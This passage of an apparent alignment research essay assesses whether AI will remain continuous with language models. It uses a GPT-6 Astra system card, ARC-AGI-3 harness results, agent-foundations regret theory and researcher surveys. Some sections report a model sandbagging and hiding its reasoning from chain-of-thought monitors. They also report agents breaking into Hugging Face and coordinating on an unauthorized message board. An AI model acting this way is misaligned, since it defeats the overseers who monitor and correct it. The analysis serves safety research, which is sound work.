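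A model with this much control could hide things. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge without getting caught. A monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11 percent of the questions Astra failed on purpose, compared with nearly all of those Sol failed on purpose. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system. The monitor caught every successful attack until OpenAI mentioned to Astra that something was reading its reasoning. Astra then wrote much less, and the monitor missed some attacks.

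Even so, Astra doesn't cross the proposed threshold. OpenAI asked it to do programming work while secretly solving math problems that took it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. A monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions detected the secret work every time, which supports the argument that long reasoning still has to pass through the text. But monitoring the text covers fewer tasks than it used to. AISI estimates that Astra can solve, without writing anything, math problems that take a person about 31 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for Sol.

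A change of architecture might explain some of the decline. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, reports that part of Astra is a looped transformer. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. OpenAI is also "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. That control grew more during reinforcement learning than it had in earlier models, and was accompanied by a greater ability to do tasks without writing out reasoning.

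Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI hasn't published which layers loop or how often. Pachocki's statement about the depth of OpenAI's models limits how much the looping could contribute, but the change could still be substantial. OpenAI could help settle the question by training two smaller models in the same way, one with loops and one without, and publishing how well monitors work on each.

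According to Kahn, Pachocki expects monitoring could become harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. If he is right, keeping the transformer unchanged wouldn't keep its reasoning readable. The decline in monitorability seems to be continuing. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the November model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

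OpenAI promises not to accept a further loss of monitoring beyond "a limit" unless it has new ways to show that alignment generalizes, but it does not give a number for that limit. Kokotajlo has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with technical specifications. A public limit would be a good start, because outsiders could then tell when a company had crossed it.

Less informative reasoning also makes Astra's good results on alignment harder to interpret. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. The monitor used the chain of thought to detect misbehavior, so some of the improvement may only mean that Astra wrote down less of its reasoning. Astra also did better on other tests that measured actions directly, so this probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

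### Ability gained after release

Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that Astra's weights change as people use it, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists its knowledge cutoff as April 2026. Like other released models, Astra stores lessons as text. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, it can keep notes when its context window fills up and search earlier windows. At launch, OpenAI called this feature experimental and planned to make it the default within weeks.

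Astra can learn a lot within a single session. One example is its play on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra worked out the rules and recorded them in its own shorthand. Running inside OpenAI's software, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote a navigation program for a maze game, then added programs to handle combat and moving guards.

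These gains may not last beyond the game, and nobody seems to have published a test of an Astra agent before and after months of use. OpenAI's "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, would be good subjects for such a test. Researchers would need access to a fixed snapshot of the model, because a better score after six months might otherwise come from an update rather than from anything the agent had learned. OpenAI may update Astra after launch, since it notes that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it launched.

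### The share of reinforcement learning

The public knows least about this sign. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but gives no breakdown. The system card doesn't disclose the total computing power or each stage's share.

Astra has more control over its reasoning than earlier models had, which suggests that reinforcement learning changed Astra in a way it hadn't changed them. The cause might be more reinforcement learning or different training tasks. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it.

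The share of computing power is also a poor measure of where a model's abilities come from. Byrnes thinks nearly all of a language model's skill comes from imitation, even after a lot of reinforcement learning. So the proposed threshold also requires the finished model to solve problems that its pretrained version can't solve in 1,000 tries. An independent auditor could check both conditions and publish only whether the model met them, so OpenAI wouldn't have to reveal its training methods to competitors.

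### Dependence on surrounding software

ARC Prize ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, the provider adapter, uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. A full run cost about $17,000 to $23,000 with the adapter and $26,000 to $50,000 with the standard harness.

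| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. Someone who tested Astra only with the standard harness would have seriously underestimated what the same weights could do. Tests of dangerous capabilities could underestimate a model in the same way.

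The adapter may simply stop the test from discarding work the model has already done. A person would also do badly on a long puzzle if they forgot everything except brief notes after each move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar gain from retaining the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

ARC Prize can't see the preserved reasoning and so calls it "opaque", but that doesn't tell us whether people could read it. It might be an ordinary chain of thought that OpenAI hides from customers, or it might include something that isn't text. If the system carried unreadable reasoning from one request to the next, it would have an unlimited silent path of the kind that worries Sheffield and colleagues.

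On this benchmark, Astra stays below the proposed threshold. Changing the software raised its best score by 37.2 points, while changing the model from Sol to Astra raised the standard score by 54.9 points, from 7.8 to 62.7 percent. This comparison isn't very informative because the adapter brought Astra close to the maximum score, leaving little room for a larger gain. A better test would run both models with both kinds of software on several harder benchmarks.

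### Capability jumps above the trend

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Astra scored 167 about 13 months later, a gain of roughly 16 points a year. Epoch puts the recent trend at 14 to 15 points a year, depending on the period. Astra's score is only about two points higher than the 165 or so expected from growth of 14 points a year after GPT-5. The pace is almost exactly 14 points a year when measured from OpenAI's o1, which scored about 142 in December 2024.

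A 15-point jump would stand out from recent progress. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. At the usual pace, seven weeks of progress adds about two points. On another composite index, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra gained six points over Sol but only tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't seem to have pulled ahead of its competitors either, since Mowshowitz describes it as about even with Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index.

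ARC-AGI-3 looks quite different. ARC Prize considers Astra a "noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities." Some news coverage exaggerated the jump by comparing Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which TNW notes came from different harnesses. Claude Opus 5 had also reached about 30 percent in July, but the rise from there to Astra's 62.7 percent in under two months is still fast.

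Such a jump doesn't require a new kind of ability. If a level takes ten correct inferences in a row, raising a model's accuracy on each inference from 78 to 95 percent raises the share of levels it finishes from about 8 to about 60 percent. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

Astra's index score is good evidence against a large jump in general ability so far, but weak evidence about whether OpenAI changed how the model works. A company could change its methods and stay on the trend line, as Alexander expects after a change of paradigm. Astra also scored near the maximum on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems. As models score near the maximum on more benchmarks, an index built from them will be less able to show a sudden advance.

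### Behavior that arises in groups

The best-documented case of group behavior predates Astra's release. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR researchers and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) used an unauthorized message board, and agents coordinated work over several days.

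Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed this coordination. The coordination is some evidence for the alternative in which danger comes from a group of ordinary agents, but it doesn't show that the group was far more capable than its members.

The group's behavior might also have come mostly from tendencies that each agent already had. Copies of one model that face the same difficult task are likely to have the same ideas, including looking for help. OpenAI found some support for this when it reviewed Sol's reasoning on similar tasks. In 43 percent of a sample of attempts, Sol speculated about other agents and whether it could contact them. Researchers could have found that tendency without running a group.

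Astra considered the possibility in under 4 percent of attempts and arguably tried to make contact in 0.2 percent. The first figure may be too low because Astra writes down less of its reasoning, but a test of actions gave a similar result. OpenAI showed each model a simulated message board full of improper instructions. Sol engaged with the board 84 percent of the time and followed the instructions 52 percent of the time, while Astra engaged 27 percent of the time and never followed them. These results suggest that training individual models can reduce at least some bad group behavior.

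But that test used messages written in advance, so it doesn't show what many Astra agents would do together. OpenAI also noticed agents in Codex contacting other agents that worked for the same user, and none of its published measurements cover this.

Developers are making it normal for agents to work in large groups. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a working operating system. To measure what the group contributes, researchers would have to give the same number of isolated agents the same computing power, then compare the results and how many rules were broken. Neither company has published such a comparison, so nobody knows whether its agents cross the proposed threshold.

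### Success of another kind of system

Astra still fits the broad definition of an LLM AI, which is based on training, so partial looping wouldn't change the classification. The competitors that match or beat it on general tests are also language models.

Robotics has recently moved toward language models, though one might expect world models to win there. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, Hindustan Times reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent, ahead of most systems built specifically to control robots. Astra scored 29.8 percent. Some specialized systems still did better than Fable, and success in a simulation may not carry over to real robots. Still, a general language model outperforming most specialized systems is the opposite of this sign of departure.

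The absence of a successful rival may partly reflect what people test. The Decoder describes Epoch's index as a measure of language model performance, and a system like V-JEPA 2 can't take most of the tests in it. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence could also make a lot of progress before they have a system to test. Organizations that run benchmarks could choose tasks that don't depend on a text interface, such as operating a computer from its screen, and invite these companies to take part before anyone knows whose systems would perform best.

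## How beliefs about continuity sort research agendas

Nobody knows yet whether a rival to language models will succeed, but alignment researchers have to choose their work now. In the cases so far, they differ in which properties of language models they expect to change, when they expect the change, and what they recommend doing about it.

| Case | What changes | When | Recommended research |
|---|---|---|---|
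| Christiano's 2016 argument | Possibly nothing basic | No date; AI within 15 years gets the most weight | Aligning AI built with known methods, especially AI that outperforms its overseers |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 plan | Details of architecture and training | No break for about five years | Amplified oversight, robust training, monitoring, access limits |
| Soares's sharp left turn | How motives generalize; perhaps the pace of progress | No date | Interpretability, work on the format of concepts, theory, many independent attempts |
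| Byrnes's brain-like AGI | Source of ability, fixed weights, readable reasoning, compute, pace, motives | 5–25 years from 2025, with at most two years' warning | Reward functions based on human social drives; protocols for isolated testing |
| LeCun's world models | Source of ability, readable reasoning | No date | Planners with explicit costs and safety terms |
| Silver and Sutton's learning from experience | Source of ability, fixed weights, readable reasoning | Beginning in 2025 | Measured rewards that users can correct |
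| Continual learning | A fixed system after release; perhaps motives | Already happening through text memory | Testing agents with their memories; safety gates for updates |
| Latent reasoning | Readable reasoning | Possible in any new model | Measuring monitorability, reporting depth, interpretability |
| Transfer to a different kind of system | Any of these properties | Perhaps after language models help to build it | Methods that researchers can repeat on the new system; trustworthy AI researchers |
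| GPT-6 Astra | Readable reasoning is weaker; general ability is near the trend | Since September 2026 | Thresholds set in advance and checked by outsiders |

Some disagreements depend more on the order in which researchers expect events to happen than on which changes they predict. Christiano and Byrnes both think there is probably a much better way to build AI than today's. Christiano thinks AI systems may find it after they take over AI research, so people need those systems to be trustworthy. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects people to find it, with language models helping about as much as any other software tool. Even if language models did find it, he would still want to work on what comes after the discovery, because most alignment researchers are already working on what comes before it.

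### Herd's division of the field

Seth Herd sorts most alignment research into two categories by what it assumes about future AI. Researchers who study current systems assume that the AI they need to align will be similar. Researchers who study idealized agents assume that nobody knows what it will look like, so they work on the fully general problem. Herd proposes a third approach, in which researchers predict the first dangerous systems in enough detail to see how their alignment is likely to fail, then look for fixes that developers would have time to use. He acknowledges that many people don't fit neatly into these categories.

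Herd gives a 50 to 90 percent chance that the first dangerous systems, meaning AI that could take control of the future from humans, will be extended language models. Developers would add abilities that people have and current models mostly lack, such as lasting memory, awareness of their own uncertainty and errors, and executive function (the ability to plan and manage one's own thinking). Herd expects developers to align these systems much as they align today's models, but he thinks the same training will have different results once the systems have these new abilities.

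Herd's estimate implies less continuity than it seems to. He would count an extended language model that had learned on the job for a year, although its developer's pre-release tests might no longer describe it. He also counts an AI that takes control by secretly aligning a stronger successor to itself, and that successor might not be a language model.

As one safeguard, Herd recommends having a separate copy of the model independently review an agent's plans before the agent acts or stores a new belief. He thinks a highly intelligent model could probably get around the review, but he expects developers to use it anyway because it also saves them from expensive mistakes.

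Herd's own forecasts show how hard this kind of prediction is. In 2023 he expected developers to turn language models into capable agents by adding software for memory and planning. Early attempts such as AutoGPT didn't quickly become useful, and he now says he was largely wrong about the speed and order of events. He was right that step-by-step reasoning would become a major focus. Even with this respectable record, a safeguard designed for one particular kind of memory could still have been years too early.

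### A theory meant to hold for any agent

Agent foundations research tries to avoid forecasting designs at all. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, for example, looks for a mathematical theory of agents that learn about their surroundings and act on what they learn. One of its main tools is regret, which measures how much an agent loses by not knowing its environment from the start. For an agent *π* in an environment *μ*,

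regret = *V*\*(*μ*) − *V*_π(*μ*)

where *V*\*(*μ*) is the best expected reward that any agent could get in that environment and *V*_π(*μ*) is what this agent gets. A typical theorem gives conditions under which an agent's regret becomes negligible over a long enough time, whichever environment in some large class it turns out to be in.

Some results about regret apply to every possible agent. Suppose an agent must open one of two doors. In one world, the left door is fatal and the right door leads to a reward of 1. In the other, the doors are reversed, and the agent cannot tell which world it is in from anything it observes. If it opens the left door with probability *x*, its expected regret is *x* in the first world and 1 − *x* in the second, so its expected regret is at least 0.5 in one of them, however intelligent the agent is. Learning theorists call an irreversible mistake like this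 a trap, and traps are a serious problem for any AI that learns by trying things.

In 2019 Kosoy proved that an agent can keep its regret low despite traps if it can sometimes let an advisor act in its place. The advisor has to avoid the traps and have some chance of choosing the best action. In the example with the doors, the agent would let the advisor choose once, see which door was safe, and use that door from then on. The proof covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, and an agent that considers finitely many hypotheses about its environment.

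The theory is presented as independent of architecture because its definitions refer only to what an agent observes, does and receives. They apply equally to a transformer, brain-like AGI and a design nobody has thought of. The claim of independence is fully justified for the result about the two doors.

The argument is less convincing for Kosoy's positive result, which concerns an algorithm she constructed for the proof. To get the same guarantee for a trained network, someone would have to show that the network asks for advice at the right times, and that probably requires learning a lot about how it works. The theory would still help researchers identify what they need to show, but the guarantee for a real system would depend on that system's design.

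### An illustrative model

A simple model can show why two people with the same belief about continuity might choose different work. The numbers in it are invented.

Let *p* be the chance that transformative AI closely resembles today's language models. Let *t* be the share of research on current models that would still be useful if it doesn't, and let *a* be the progress that a researcher makes per hour. An hour of work on current models is then worth

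*a*[*p* + (1 − *p*)*t*].

For work on a specific alternative, let *q* be the chance that this alternative arrives, *s* the share of the work that would be useful if something else arrives, and *b* the progress per hour. An hour is worth

*b*[*q* + (1 − *q*)*s*].

Suppose a researcher thinks continuity is unlikely (*p* = 0.3) and gives one alternative an even chance (*q* = 0.5). The researcher expects 40 percent of the work on current models to transfer (*t* = 0.4), but only 10 percent of the work on the alternative (*s* = 0.1). Progress on the alternative is half as fast as on current models (*a* = 1, *b* = 0.5) because there is no system to experiment on.

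| Assumptions | Hour on current models | Hour on the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.58 | 0.275 |
| Nothing transfers from current models (*t* = 0) | 0.30 | 0.275 |
| Work on the alternative is as fast (*b* = 1) | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Both changes | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| As above, but continuity is impossible (*p* = 0) | 0.40 | 0.275 |

With the original numbers, the researcher should study current models despite thinking that the alternative is more likely. This holds even if the researcher is certain that continuity will fail. It also holds if only *t* or only *b* changes, although the two kinds of work then become nearly equal in value. Work on the alternative is clearly better only if work on current models doesn't transfer and work on the alternative is as fast as work on current models.

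A theoretical result that held for any AI would keep its full value whichever kind arrived. The value of an hour of such work would therefore equal the progress made in it, and with the original numbers that progress would have to exceed 0.58 to beat an hour on current models. Supporters of agent foundations can conclude that the theoretical work is worth more by expecting either little transfer or little progress from experiments. Critics who think current methods can't address alignment's central problem are in effect setting *a* close to zero, in which case *p* hardly matters.

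The model leaves out several things that could reverse its results. It does not account for deadlines, although half a solution may be worthless if the AI arrives before the other half. It also assumes that an hour of progress prevents the same amount of harm in every case. Someone who agrees with Byrnes that brain-like AGI would almost certainly be ruthless by default might give work on it more weight, or less if the problem looked hopeless. Using a single number *t* also hides large differences between kinds of work. Work on written reasoning may not transfer at all, while trustworthy language models could help with almost any successor.

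Research can also change which AI gets built. Herd developed a theory of how the brain produces a series of thoughts but chose not to publish it in case it brought AGI closer. He now thinks it wouldn't have. But a researcher with a more promising theory of brain-like AI would face the same choice, and work that hastened such a system could do more harm than good.

### Where the belief doesn't predict the agenda

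People who expect continuity disagree about how much alignment work is left. Adrià Garriga-Alonso said in an interview for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) that deep learning had produced all the breakthroughs since 2010 and that he saw no reason for this to change before human-level AI. He later quit his job in AI safety. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him as saying there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. He argues that because progress has been so smooth, developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure.

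Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agrees that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. But he told Transformer that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. Greenblatt and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger also expect the hardest problems to come with superhuman systems. They disagree with Garriga-Alonso about whether people can learn the right lessons from small failures. If people can't recognize a superhuman model's mistakes, they may learn nothing from them, even if the model's abilities grew gradually.

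Other pessimists expect language models to become dangerous by changing in the ways that Byrnes predicts for a new kind of AI. He points out that he and they may worry about the same features. If so, both would want to know, for example, how a system's motives change when it keeps learning by itself, even though they disagree about which system will do this first.

Some people who doubt continuity study current models anyway. In his interview for *Big Picture AI Safety*, Greenblatt said that general, transformative models might need to reason in ways that go beyond language, probably with a deeper recurrent architecture. He has since helped investigate what OpenAI's language model agents did to Hugging Face. Herd gives up to a 50 percent chance that transformative AI will be something other than an extended language model, but he has built his research around language models.

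Two other interviewees thought researchers should concentrate on the current paradigm, regardless of how likely it was to lead to human-level AI, because they can study language models now but not a system that doesn't exist yet. Similarly, someone who is more likely to die of heart disease than to be killed by a truck should still watch a truck coming toward them. This argument raises *a* in the model without raising *p*. It fails if both *p* and *t* are close to zero, because fast progress on an irrelevant system doesn't help.

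A person can also expect AI to stay much the same while its alignment methods change completely. Commenting on a 2026 poll, Michael Dickens wrote that he didn't expect any current alignment approach to work, and that a successful one would look nothing like pretraining or post-training. His forecast is about the solution and leaves open whether the dangerous system will be a language model.

### How researchers are distributed

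Byrnes guesses that more than 95 percent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance treat language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence, including nearly everyone at the leading laboratories, the government AI security institutes and several policy organizations. He also scrolled through 20 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, before he found one that neither concerned today's language models nor assumed they would lead continuously to superintelligence.

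One run of 20 posts is weak evidence for such a high figure. Even if only 90 percent of posts were of that kind, 20 in a row would occur about 12 percent of the time. Posts also reflect what people work on, which can differ from what they expect, as it does for the researchers described above.

Byrnes acknowledges a version of this problem. Many of the people he has in mind would, if asked directly, say that important changes are possible, but they answer every other question about AI as if they expected none. His guess is therefore about the assumption behind their work, and a survey of their forecasts could find much more doubt without proving him wrong.

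The interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* come closest to such a survey. The interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts what the first human-level AI would look like, meaning AI that could do roughly all economically valuable mental work more cheaply than people. Seven expected something not radically different from the language models of the time, most likely with changes to training and added software. Four expected something quite different. The report counts no clear answer from the other six. Even if all six had agreed with the first seven, that group's share would have been 76 percent.

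The doubters had different reasons for thinking that transformative AI might not resemble today's language models. Adam Gleave thought developers might run out of training data before language models reached human level. Daniel Filan pointed out that many people had once expected the first general AI to resemble AlphaGo, and thought people might be making the same mistake with language models. David Krueger gave a 60 to 80 percent chance that developers would build human-level AI mainly from deep learning, but expected it to need many parts that nobody had invented yet. He thought AI could automate the tedious tuning that makes complicated combinations of networks impractical today.

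The interviews took place between March 2023 and February 2024, so some of these people may have changed their minds. The interviewer chose them partly for their diversity of opinion, and nobody from MIRI took part. The sample is much too small to estimate a percentage for the field, but it suggests that more than one in twenty people in the field explicitly doubted continuity.

Larger surveys mostly cover topics other than continuity. In 2024, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reported the views of about 125 alignment researchers, who considered capability evaluations and interpretability the most promising work and theoretical approaches the least. Most also thought that the field wasn't on track to solve alignment and that its research covered too few of the plausible approaches. Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability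 are popular because they bring quick, measurable and prestigious results. If so, the popularity of research on current models is weaker evidence of what researchers expect from future AI than it seems.

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (February 2026) asked 59 leaders when AGI would arrive but not what kind of system it would be. Those who gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2032 leaned toward putting more resources into preventing takeover by misaligned AI, while those with later dates leaned toward putting in fewer. Beliefs about timing may therefore affect priorities as much as beliefs about continuity do. Commenters objected that the event where the survey was held drew mainly from one intellectual circle and underrepresented others, including MIRI's.

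In the 2026 poll that Dickens commented on, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*) asked people whether they agreed that robust alignment requires some intervention during pretraining. They meant "disagree" to cover both people who think post-training is enough and people who think a new paradigm is needed, so the answers can't separate those groups. CaML, which studies how to make AI compassionate, reports a separate survey in *What is the alignment community thinking*, with 1,444 votes across 15 polls on topics such as AI-caused suffering and deceptive AI. It reports no finding about continuity. CaML also calls for more careful research on where the field agrees and disagrees.

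The AAAI survey described earlier mainly reached academics who study AI in general, so it can't show what alignment researchers believe.

The distribution of researchers matters because an extra researcher usually adds less to a crowded area. Suppose progress grows with the logarithm of the hours spent, so each doubling adds the same amount. If 95 people study current models and 5 study the alternative, the values in the first row of the model become 0.58 ÷ 95 = 0.006 and 0.275 ÷ 5 = 0.055 for one more person. Adding that person to the alternative is about nine times better, although an hour on current models looked twice as valuable before accounting for crowding. The real advantage is probably different, since logarithmic returns are only an assumption and the people outside the majority are spread across several alternatives and kinds of theory.

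A researcher deciding where to work would learn a lot from a survey that asked people which properties of language models they expect to last, for how long, and what they are working on. Asking only whether language models will "scale to AGI" would put Herd and someone who expects no important changes in the same group.
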